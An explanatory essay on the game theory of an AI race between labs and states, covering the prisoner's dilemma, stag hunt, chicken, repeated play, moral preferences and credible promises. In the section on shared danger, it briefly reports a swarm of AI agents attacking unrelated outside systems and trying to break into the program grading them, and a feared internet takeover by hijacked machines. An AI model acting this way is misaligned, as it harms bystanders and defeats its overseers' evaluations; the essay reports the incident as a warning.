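# Moral commitments and game theory: how rival states and laboratories could avoid a dangerous race to advanced AI

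## Background: the race as a game, and what a moral commitment is

In an AI race, several developers, or the states behind them, compete to build the most advanced artificial intelligence first. Safety work takes time and computing power, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to cut it, as do rivals who want to keep up. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when such rivals can hold back together. Ethics matters because some of them say they would hold back on principle, and it is unclear how much difference a principle makes when a rival does not share it.

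### The players and the prize

AI companies are competing with each other, and so are the United States and China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an overview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. The gap between their models is much smaller. In December 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in *China’s AI runs on American chips* that the best Chinese models were about six and a half months behind the American ones.

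Companies are racing for market share and investors' cash, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which notes that Anthropic advertised a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. Governments talk about power. President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, The New Indian Express). There is also a moral case for leading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that a company in the lead can do more to move its competitors towards safer practice.

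Not everyone accepts that first place is worth so much. The economist Jason Furman, in an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?*, sees no finish line, and expects the very best model to matter for cybersecurity and some research while most users get by with less. This disagreement matters because the value of winning partly determines what kind of game the rivals are in.

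The rivals face a common danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat loss of control over a superintelligent system as a public harm that falls on the developer and the rival alike. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this disaster as ending both firms' profits for good, whichever firm caused it. A small-scale warning came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. That would harm others besides the company that built the agents.

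Each side wants to win, but both want to avoid the same catastrophe. Thomas Schelling, a founder of modern strategic theory, argued in 1960 that rivals in this position can both have reason to hold back, and Fudenberg and Koh start from that point. But it is difficult to be the first to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), one of several calls that year to slow down, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone.

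### The example race game

That pressure can be modeled as a game with players, strategies and payoffs. The players are two rivals, A and B, who may be laboratories or states. Each has two strategies, to hold back (develop at a cautious pace) or to race (develop at full speed with less safety work). The payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player, and they need not measure money or selfish interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), players pursuing any goals can fall into the trap described next.

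| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Both choose without knowing what the other has chosen.

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. B's position is the same, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

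A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium in the table, since a player who stops racing while the other continues falls from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either player can rise from 3 to 4 by racing. The outcomes in which only one player races are not equilibria either, because the player holding back can rise from 0 to 2 by racing too.

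Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing in this form in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) in order to dispute it. They warn against reading much into the particular numbers. The argument so far depends only on the order of the numbers, but their size starts to matter once players are unsure of each other or meet again.

The payoffs in this table give each player two separate reasons to race, which Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, calls greed and fear. Greed is what a player gains by racing against a rival who holds back (4 − 3 = 1). Fear is the loss it avoids by racing against a rival who races (2 − 0 = 2). A prisoner's dilemma has both, and a solution has to address both. Suppose an outside authority fines anyone who races. A fine of 2.5 cuts the lone racer's payoff to 1.5 and the mutual racers' to −0.5, so holding back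 becomes the better choice in every case. A fine of 1.5 removes greed, but a player who expects its rival to race will still race. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats changes to payoffs as one of the main ways to promote cooperation between states that have no authority above them.

This assumes that the players care how well they do, not only whether they are ahead. If each cares only about its margin over the other, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth 0, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other player gets −4, so mutual restraint is no better than mutual racing. Some real politics resembles this. When Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough to permit a slowdown, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies on offer implied that a larger lead is always better. Chamberlin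 (1989), in *Ethics and Game Theory*, quoted an old warning that comparing scores only breeds self-destructive envy, unless the goal is to destroy the other player.

### Two neighbouring games: stag hunt and chicken

Change one number in the race game and it becomes a different game.

| Game | Both hold back | One races alone (racer, other) | Both race | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 4, 0 | 2 each | 1 | 2 |
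| Stag hunt | 3 each | 2.5, 0 | 2 each | −0.5 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 each | 4, 0 | −1 each | 1 | −1 |

In the stag hunt, the payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because even a lone racer runs a serious risk of the shared disaster. Neither player gains by racing if the other holds back. There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer the first. The name comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare.

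The remaining obstacle is doubt. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good only when p is 0.8 or more. A player who is 70 percent sure that its rival will hold back still does better on average by racing, even though neither side wants to exploit the other. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by Jervis that shaped the study of arms races, describes a similar predicament among states: without an authority to enforce rules, policies that reward everyone if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. The cure is trust and grounds for it, such as inspections, a record of kept promises or small first steps that a rival can check, so fines are not strictly necessary.

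In chicken, the payoff from mutual racing changes from 2 to −1. Two reckless projects at once are so dangerous that a player facing a determined racer would rather yield and take 0. If neither player chooses at random, one side races and the other yields in equilibrium, and each wants to be the one that races. Trust does not help, because a player who is sure its rival will hold back does better by racing. If the two fail to coordinate and choose at random, each races half the time in equilibrium. Both then race in one case out of four, and each averages 1.5.

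Players in chicken need an agreed way to decide who yields. Even a public coin toss would do. If both sides accept that the loser holds back, neither gains by ignoring the result, the worst outcome never happens, and each averages a payoff of 2. Taking turns or paying the side that yields could serve the same purpose. Without such a rule, each player is tempted to be the first to commit irreversibly to not yielding, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the oncoming car must swerve. Clifton worries that both may do this at once.

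The three games fit different parts of AI competition. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks based on game theory, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. People disagree about which game best describes the race as a whole. None will describe it completely because, as Clifton notes, real states have private information about their own strength, negotiate over long periods and can partly observe each other.

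### Playing more than once

The rivals also interact repeatedly. Laboratories release one model after another, and a rival who cheats this year faces the response next year. In a prisoner's dilemma, repeated play can make restraint worthwhile even though the payoffs in each round stay the same.

Suppose that A and B play the race game over and over, and that each adopts the same policy: hold back until the other races, then race forever. Let w be the weight a player puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth w now, a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth w², and so on. A player who always holds back gets 3 in every round:

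3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

A player who breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 2 in every round afterwards:

4 + 2w + 2w² + … = 4 + 2w/(1 − w)

Restraint is at least as good as a breach when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 4(1 − w) + 2w, which simplifies to 3 ≥ 4 − 2w, and therefore

w ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2

A player who breaches gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, so a player will hold back only if it cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one. A player would also have reason to carry out the threat, because racing back is the best reply once the other side is racing for good.

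The weight w combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes little mathematical difference which of them w stands for. For AI, the chance of a next round may matter more. A laboratory might value next year's results at 90 percent of this year's but see an even chance that somebody wins the race outright before then. Its effective weight would be 0.45, which is below the threshold, so it would break the agreement despite being patient. Future rounds give players a reason for restraint if Furman is right that there is no finish line, but much less of one if there will be a decisive winner, or if the players merely believe there will be.

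The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If mutual racing is worth 1 instead of 2, the necessary weight falls to 1/3; if a lone racer can win 5 instead of 4, it rises to 2/3. Jervis concluded more generally in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* that cooperation is more likely when each side gains little by exploiting the other and both lose a lot from mutual conflict.

Cooperation breaks down if both sides know which round is the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both race. That leaves them no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the players did not race in every round. In written comments on the experiment, John Nash distinguished games with a fixed end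 from games without one, and described the threat of permanent retaliation as an equilibrium in the latter.

Permanent retaliation is harsh, though, because one misread signal starts a race that never stops. A milder policy, tit for tat, begins by holding back and then copies the rival's previous move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and in the race game it sustains restraint at the same weight of 1/2. Its reputation has since declined, and it came fourteenth of fifty in the closest later re-run. Both policies require each side to notice a breach in time to respond.

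Even with enough patience, restraint is only one of the possible equilibria. With w at 3/4, two players who both use permanent retaliation get 12 each in total. A player who always races against a retaliator gets 10 and leaves the other with 6, and two who always race get 8 each. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. The forum essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues this more generally, and says that reputation and contracts have a similar effect to repetition. Repetition removes the gain from cheating, but each side still has to believe that the other will start by holding back.

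### Preference, commitment, promise, enforcement

So far the players have held back only when doing so improved their payoffs. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people do not always choose this way. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace his argument to a distinction between three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen illustrates the last two with an example about torture, quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012). Someone who feels sick at knowing that another person is being tortured, and acts to stop it, acts from sympathy. Someone who feels no worse off, but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, acts from commitment. Commitment can therefore lead people to choose what is worse for them.

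Applied to rivals in a race, with promises and laws added, this gives four things that discussions of AI restraint often run together.

A player has a moral preference if it cares about others' payoffs, or about acting by a rule that everyone could follow. A laboratory has one if it counts the harm an AI disaster would do to strangers as its own loss. Fudenberg and Koh remark that such firms would find it easier to keep capability from getting ahead of safety work. A moral preference changes the payoffs in the table, but the player still weighs it against everything else it wants, and a large enough prize can outweigh it.

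A moral commitment is a policy of restraint held on moral grounds and kept even when breaking it would serve one's narrow interests. In November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if its leaders ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. If sincere, this is a moral commitment. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is, because a company gives up little by stating a commitment until it has to act on it. Conduct that requires a sacrifice is better evidence. For example, Segal recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute between them over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

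A player can keep a strategic promise without any ethical motive, because breaking it would lose the player more later, through retaliation or a ruined reputation, than it would gain now, as in the repeated game. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. That pledge is a strategic promise to the extent that OpenAI keeps it because its rivals keep theirs.

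In an enforced agreement, a third party punishes anyone who breaks the terms. A government could do this for AI companies by passing and enforcing the legal speed limits on self-improving AI that Amodei has proposed, but the United States and China have no authority above them to enforce an agreement between them.

All four can look the same from outside for years, because in each case a rival holds back, but they fail under different conditions. A preference may fail as the prize grows, a strategic promise may fail as the last round approaches or when a breach would go unseen, and an enforced agreement may fail when the enforcer is weak. A real moral commitment holds under all these conditions, but it can leave its holder with 0 while the rival takes 4. Nor does it always help if the rival believes in the commitment. In the stag hunt, a rival convinced that A will hold back whatever happens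 does best by holding back too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, or in chicken, a rival with the same conviction can expect to collect 4 by racing. The question is which of these four, alone or together, can keep rival laboratories and states from a destabilising race, and under what conditions.

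## Moral preferences: how a player's ethics change the game

A moral preference can turn the race game into a different game. We treat the numbers used so far as material payoffs, meaning what each player gets in profit, power or safety. The new game depends on whether a player cares about its rival, wants to act by a rule that everyone could follow, or is disposed to keep bargains with others who keep theirs.

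### Caring about the rival

People often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, and CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* offers altruism as one possible explanation. Suppose player A's utility, which it tries to maximize, is its own payoff plus a fraction *a* of player B's payoff. A is selfish if *a* is 0 and cares as much about B as about itself if *a* is 1.

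| Outcome | Material payoffs (A, B) | A's utility | With *a* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3 + 3*a* | 4.5 |
| A races alone | 4, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A holds back alone | 0, 4 | 4*a* | 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2 + 2*a* | 3 |

If B holds back, A does at least as well by holding back when 3 + 3*a* ≥ 4, which means *a* must be at least 1/3. If B races, A does at least as well by holding back only when 4*a* ≥ 2 + 2*a*, which means *a* must be at least 1. Two players whose concern for each other lies between 1/3 and 1 are therefore in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma.

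Sen (1967) distinguished these two games in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a discussion of how much a society should save. In the isolation paradox, nobody wants to save more, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if they all saved more. In the assurance problem, each person will save more if assured that the others will too. Sen later argued that ethics can move people from the first game to the second. If two people in a prisoner's dilemma act as though they had the preferences of an assurance game, and trust each other to do so, both end up better off even by their original, selfish preferences.

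Players who care about each other's interests still need trust. Suppose A gives B's interests half the weight of its own (*a* = 1/2) and thinks B will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4.5p + 2(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 4p + 3(1 − p), so holding back is at least as good only if p ≥ 2/3. Two laboratories with this weight would still race if each thought the other only 60 percent likely to hold back. The general condition is p ≥ (2 − 2*a*)/(1 + *a*), so a weight of 0.8 lowers the required probability to about 22 percent. A bigger prize for racing alone raises the weight needed. If a lone racer wins 5 instead of 4, a player needs a weight of 2/3, not 1/3, before it will hold back even when its rival is certain to do the same.

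In the race game, an altruist who gives the rival's payoff a weight below 1 will still race if it knows the rival will, because it prefers 2 each to 0 for itself and 4 for the rival. But in chicken, yielding is already the best reply to a racer, and a weight of 1/3 makes holding back best in every case. A selfish rival who knows the altruist's weight will therefore race and get 4.

A player with a negative weight is spiteful, and at *a* = −1 it cares only about its margin over the other player. Enmity, a related attitude, makes a rival's safe victory worse than one's own.

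Laboratory A may care more about bystanders than about its rival, B. If A counts the harm its racing does to bystanders as its own loss, that loss works like a fine on racing, and a large enough loss removes both greed and fear as motives to race. But this assumes that A's racing adds the same harm whether or not B races. If one reckless project is enough to cause a disaster, A adds little harm by joining a race that B has already started, so concern for bystanders gives A less reason to hold back when B races.

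### Acting as everyone should

A laboratory might also hold back because it thinks all laboratories ought to, regardless of how this affects its rival. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, formalize this idea. Their *homo moralis* gives weight 1 − k to the payoff it will actually get, and weight k to the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does. The idea comes from Kant's categorical imperative, the command to act only on a maxim that one could will to be a universal law. At k = 0 the player is the selfish agent of textbook economics, and at k = 1 it considers only what would happen if everyone did the same.

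| Outcome | A's actual payoff | A's payoff if both acted like A | A's utility | With k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races alone | 4 | 2 | 4 − 2k | 2.8 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | 3 | 3k | 1.8 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If B holds back, A does at least as well by holding back when 3 ≥ 4 − 2k, so k must be at least 1/2. If B races, the condition is 3k ≥ 2, so k must be at least 2/3. Below 1/2, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1/2 and 2/3, it is a stag hunt, and at k = 0.6 a player will hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Above 2/3, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

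The lower threshold, (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), equals the patience that restraint requires in repeated play, because in both cases the player weighs the gain from racing alone against the loss from both racing. *Homo moralis* only imagines the rival racing too, whereas in the repeated game the rival does race in response.

*Homo moralis* and the altruist behave differently towards a rival that is sure to race. With k above 2/3, *homo moralis* holds back and accepts a payoff of 0, while an altruist that puts weight k on its rival's payoff races. But the altruist is more generous in one of Alger and Weibull's examples, where two people contribute to a shared good. It does more than *homo moralis* to make up for a partner who contributes little, because it cares how the partner fares.

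A player with k above 2/3 appears to have made a moral commitment to hold back, but it is still weighing payoffs. At k = 0.7, it will race against a cautious rival if the payoff for racing alone exceeds about 5.3.

The same ethics also helps in other games. In a stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier, k above 2/3 removes the need for trust. In the hawk-dove game, which is similar to chicken, Alger and Weibull found that the chance of aggressive play falls steadily as k rises and reaches zero at k = 1. AI competition has more than two players, and *Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2016) extends the theory to groups of any size. In this version, a moral player considers what would happen if one other player copied it, then two, and so on up to all of them, and gives each case its own weight.

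### Roemer's Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer also starts from Kant, but he changes how players reason rather than what they want. Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, explain the idea with fishers who share a lake. A selfish fisher asks whether to fish longer while everyone else carries on as before. Each ignores the harm to the others, so together they overfish. A Kantian fisher asks whether everyone should fish longer by the same factor. The fishers are in a Kantian equilibrium when none of them would like everyone's fishing time to change by the same factor. This equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no change could help one fisher without hurting another.

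In the race game the players can scale the probability of holding back. If both hold back with probability p, each gets on average

3p² + 4p(1 − p) + 0 + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + p²

This rises until p = 1. Two players who race some of the time would therefore both like to scale up their restraint, and full restraint passes the test. Always racing also passes, because a zero probability of restraint stays zero when multiplied by any number, but Curry and Roemer set this solution aside as trivial. Full restraint remains the solution only if the lone racer's payoff is 6 or less. At 7, each Kantian would hold back three times in four, because occasional solo races raise both players' average payoff.

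That last result shows a weakness of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. When the lone racer gets 7, the pair's total payoff is highest if only one races, and agreeing to toss a coin for the roles would give each player 3.5 on average. Two Kantians choosing independently each get only about 3.1 on average. For this reason, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, define moral play by the pair's total payoff, which lets partners take different roles.

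Alger and Weibull distinguish *homo moralis* from Roemer's Kantians. *Homo moralis* has unusual preferences but reasons in the ordinary way, with correct expectations about what others will do. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) notes that each agent in a Kantian equilibrium maximises her own payoff. A company that cared only about profit could in principle reason as a Kantian, by asking what would happen to its profits if the whole industry slowed down. But it is unclear why the company should ask this, since its own slowdown does not make anyone else slow down.

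It would also need a way to deal with rivals who do not reason this way. Curry and Roemer assume that a Kantian who recognises a selfish opponent also plays selfishly. Sloev and Lianos (2026) found in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* that the Kantian does not need to switch if it measures contributions from the right starting point.

Suppose that each unit of safety work is worth 1 to each of two laboratories, and that doing x units costs a laboratory x²/2. A self-interested laboratory does 1 unit, and two such laboratories get 1.5 each. A Kantian laboratory chooses an amount of work that it would not want to change if both laboratories had to scale their work by the same factor. Two Kantians do 2 units each and get 2 each. If a Kantian meets a self-interested laboratory and applies this test to all safety work, it does about 1.6 units and gets 1.3, while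 the other does 1 unit and gets 2.1. If the Kantian applies the test only to work beyond what self-interest would produce, it does no extra work, because the self-interested laboratory does none and scaling zero still gives zero. Both then get 1.5. Two Kantians who apply the test this way can still get 2 each, provided that they settle on the better of their two equilibria. Whether rivals can exploit a Kantian laboratory thus depends on which safety work it counts as a contribution.

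### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest without assuming any moral preferences. *Morals From Rationality Alone* (Messina and Wiens, 2020) places the book in the most austere strand of social contract theory. On this view, a moral principle is justified only if rational people who considered nothing but their own interests would agree to live by it.

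Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever pays best at the moment of choice, so in the race game it races. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair and mutually beneficial bargain as long as it expects its partner to keep it too. Towards anyone else it behaves like a straightforward maximiser. The argument for being constrained has six steps:

1. Players can cultivate dispositions as well as choose single actions, and the rational disposition is the one that pays best overall.
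2. Some profitable bargains are open only to players whom others expect to keep them.
3. Players are translucent: others can read their dispositions imperfectly, but better than by guessing.
4. Constrained maximisers can therefore often find each other, and get 3 each where straightforward maximisers get 2.
5. If these gains are larger than the losses from trusting the wrong partner, the constrained disposition pays better.
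6. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when breaking the bargain would pay more.

Step 5 is a matter of arithmetic. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let m be the probability that two of them recognise each other and both hold back, and e the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In the race game, the average payoffs are

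constrained: 2 + rm − 2(1 − r)e

straightforward: 2 + 2re

The constrained disposition does better when rm > 2e, or m/e > 2/r. Constrained players must therefore judge others more accurately when they are rarer. If half the population is constrained, successful recognition must be more than four times as likely as being fooled, so with m at 0.8, e must be below 0.2. If only one player in ten is constrained, recognition must be more than twenty times as likely, and with the same m, e must be below 0.04.

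Many critics attack step 6. A laboratory may well benefit from being the kind that keeps bargains, because others will then make bargains with it. But once the rival has held back, the laboratory gains even more by breaking the bargain, and a purely self-interested player has no evident reason to keep to a disposition that has already secured the rival's restraint.

Later attempts to derive morality from self-interest have run into similar trouble. Michael Moehler limited the project to parties who disagree deeply about morality and will fight if they cannot agree, which makes them more like hostile states. He argued that even they would accept a principle that guarantees each side's basic needs and divides the rest by bargaining power. Messina and Wiens rebuilt the argument as a repeated game in which every failure to agree leads to a damaging fight. They found that Moehler's conclusion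 follows only with assumptions that go beyond ordinary rationality. If they are right, players must already have at least some moral commitments when the game begins.

### Which preferences survive competition

Ethics that help two players who share them may still lose out under competition. Investors can move their money from a cautious laboratory to a faster one, and boards and voters can replace cautious leaders. Economists study this with models where preferences determine how players behave, and material payoffs determine which preferences spread. These models usually describe large populations over long periods, but an AI race has a handful of players and perhaps few rounds, so the models are better guides to the direction of competitive pressure than to its speed.

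Whether moral preferences spread depends largely on whether players can see each other's preferences. Suppose that a share s of the players are Kantians, who hold back with their own kind and race against anyone else. If everyone can tell who is a Kantian, two Kantians get 3 each and all other pairs get 2 each. Kantians then average 2 + s and selfish players average 2, so Kantians spread. If nobody can tell, and the Kantians hold back with everyone, a Kantian averages 3s and a selfish player averages 4s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 2s, which is always more. Curry and Roemer proved that in prisoner's dilemmas generally, visible Kantians drive out selfish players, while hidden Kantians either behave selfishly or die out. Kantians can't rely on a secret signal to recognize each other for long, because a selfish player gains by learning the signal and then racing.

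Hidden moral preferences can survive if players tend to meet others of their own type. Suppose a few racers appear in a population that holds back. A player who holds back gets 3. If a racer meets another racer with probability t, it gets 4(1 − t) + 2t = 4 − 2t on average, so racers do worse when t is above 1/2. *Homo moralis* makes the same calculation with k in place of t, but it only imagines that its partner will act as it does, while a rare racer's partner actually does so with probability t. Alger and Weibull showed in general that evolution favours a degree of morality equal to this tendency to meet one's own type, which they call the index of assortativity. The index is 1/2 for siblings who take their values from their parents, and 0 for strangers who meet at random, among whom selfishness is stable. They conclude that the same person may be moral in the family and selfish in the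 market. Governments in Washington and Beijing face each other whatever their values are, so this mechanism gives them little help.

Players may also choose their partners. In Wang and Wu's model, neither pure selfishness nor pure concern for the joint payoff is sure to prevail, because selfish pairs may play inefficiently and selfless players may accept too small a share. When preferences are visible, two other types can do well. One puts efficient play first and its own share second. The other cares only about dealings with its own kind, and seeks the largest total payoff within that group. When preferences are hidden, only the second, parochial type keeps its advantage. This suggests that laboratories or states with similar values could cooperate closely among themselves, but that the same ethics would give them no reason to value a deal with a rival bloc.

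AI systems may become a way to show good intentions. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) imagine people who can delegate their choices to a "moral" AI that can only cooperate or to an unconstrained one, and the other side can see which they chose. Some users are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs of the race game and an extra benefit of 2, conditional cooperators would need to make up 2/3 of the population to cooperate without the moral AI. With it, some cooperation begins once they exceed 2/5. But selfish users keep the unconstrained AI and exploit those who chose the moral one. The conditional cooperators' share then shrinks towards 2/5, at which point nobody wants the moral AI.

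Ao and Wu found that letting people refuse partners can stop this decline. If users of the moral AI turn away everyone else, even selfish people have a reason to adopt it, and everyone gets 3. Other equilibria in which selfish people do better are still possible. This remedy only partly applies to laboratories, which can refuse to share research or do business with a reckless competitor but cannot refuse to have it as a rival.

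Selection can favour spite as well as kindness. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a study by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton from the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts from a game in which each player chooses a level of activity that helps or harms the other. Earlier theorists had shown that if players know each other's preferences, the surviving players give the other's payoff a weight of g/(2 − g), where g is positive if the activity helps and negative if it harms. With g = 1/2, the survivors are altruists with a weight of 1/3. With g = −1/2, they are spiteful, with a weight of −1/5. A player known to be spiteful poses a threat that makes a selfish opponent reduce its activity, but two spiteful players do worse than two selfish ones. Racing harms a rival, so AI competition seems closer to the spiteful case.

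DiGiovanni and colleagues then added players who ignore the other side's preferences and always take the same action. If working out a best reply lowers a player's payoff at all, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the selfish equilibrium action by habit, rather than to act from altruism or spite. Preferences about others return when players face several games and keeping a separate habit for each lowers their payoff more than keeping one general attitude. In their simulations with one strongly harmful game and one mildly helpful one, spite was close to full strength once about a tenth of encounters were the harmful game. On this model, two states that clash over trade or territory could bring hostility from those disputes into an AI race, even where it serves neither of them.

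### Does Kant require restraint?

Alger, Weibull and Roemer all invoke Kant, but Mark White argued in 2009 that Kant's own ethics does not require cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The categorical imperative rules out a maxim that would defeat its own purpose if everyone adopted it, or that would undermine people's freedom to pursue what is good. A prisoner who confesses to get a shorter sentence passes both tests, since all prisoners could do the same. White also did not think that confessing treats the other prisoner merely as a means. Kant did recognize a duty to help others, but as an imperfect one that leaves people some choice about when and how to help, so staying silent would be good but not obligatory.

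The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 do not change, because they follow from the payoffs and the weight k, whatever the preference is called. White's argument does weaken the claim that anyone who takes Kant seriously must hold back, but it applies only partly to AI. The two prisoners endanger only each other, while racing laboratories may endanger billions of people who have no say, and it is harder to deny that this uses people merely as means. Kant also expressly condemned making a promise with no intention of keeping it, so a laboratory that pledged to hold back while planning to race would clearly violate his ethics. Kant's ethics therefore supports honest agreements more firmly than it supports restraint without an agreement.

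### Can a state or a company have morals?

The analysis so far has treated each player as one person. Sceptics can object that states pursue power and companies pursue profit, and that only the people inside them have morals. Chamberlin concluded that game theory cannot easily solve political dilemmas because political actors are egoists, although it can help show where they might cooperate.

Game theory requires only that players rank outcomes in a reasonably consistent way, so they need not have feelings. Alger and Weibull treat profit as the material payoff when the players are firms, but their framework separates a player's material payoff from its goals. If a laboratory regularly gives up revenue to reduce risks to outsiders, including their welfare in its goals with a positive weight describes its conduct as well as it would describe a person's.

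A company may not have consistent preferences, even if each of its directors does. Suppose that three directors must choose whether their company should halt, slow down or race. The first prefers halting, then slowing down, then racing. The second prefers slowing down, then racing, then halting. The third prefers racing, then halting, then slowing down. Different majorities prefer halting to slowing down, slowing down to racing, and racing to halting. The board therefore has no consistent ranking, and the order in which it votes may decide the outcome.

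Leaders also act on behalf of other people. A president who gave a foreign rival's interests half the weight of the nation's own might seem to betray the voters, and a chief executive has obligations to shareholders. These duties are a stronger objection to altruism towards the rival than to concern about a shared disaster, because the disaster would harm the same voters and shareholders.

Finally, an organisation's ethics can change suddenly. An election or a boardroom vote may replace a leader whose k is 0.7 with one whose k is 0.3. Staff can provide some continuity. If many of them would leave a reckless laboratory, as some of the 1,171 employees who called for a slowdown in 2026 might, even an indifferent board has a reason to hold back. A rival deciding whether to trust the laboratory must therefore judge its present leaders, their likely successors and the staff who could refuse to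 work for them.

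## Promises to hold back: what makes them believable

A laboratory that wants a rival's trust can start by promising to hold back. The promise is easy to make and does not by itself change the payoffs. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and how much they can achieve depends on the game.

### When words are enough

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a promise to hold back achieves very little. If A makes the promise, A still gains by breaking it whatever B does, and B does better by racing whether or not it believes A. In experiments, many people keep such promises anyway, but a government deciding on its security may not want to count on that.

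In the stag hunt, where a lone racer gets only 2.5, the same promise can be enough to make both sides hold back. B needs to be at least 80 percent sure that A will hold back, and a promise may raise B's confidence from 70 percent to 80. If B then holds back, A gets 3 by keeping its word and 2.5 by breaking it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the laboratory Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, for a similar reason. He wrote that it helps to establish common knowledge that AI companies may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

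The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to hold back may give no information about a player's plans. Suppose A is frightened and has already decided to race. It still wants B to hold back, because racing alone is worth 2.5 and mutual racing only 2, so it will promise restraint just as it would if it meant to hold back. If racing alone were worth less than mutual racing, say 1.5, only a player who meant to hold back would gain from promising to, and B could believe the promise. When racing alone is worth more, the promise works only if B takes it at face value.

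In chicken, a believable promise to hold back simply tells the rival that it is safe to race.

Rivals also may not know which game they are in. B can't see whether A values racing alone at 2.5 or at 4. A would say 2.5 in either case, so A has to do more than talk to be believed.

### Giving up options

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by giving up some of its freedom. The familiar examples are threats, such as a general burning the bridges behind his own army to show that it will not retreat. Promises work the same way. Schelling's example was a company's legal capacity to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because no lender could hold it to its word.

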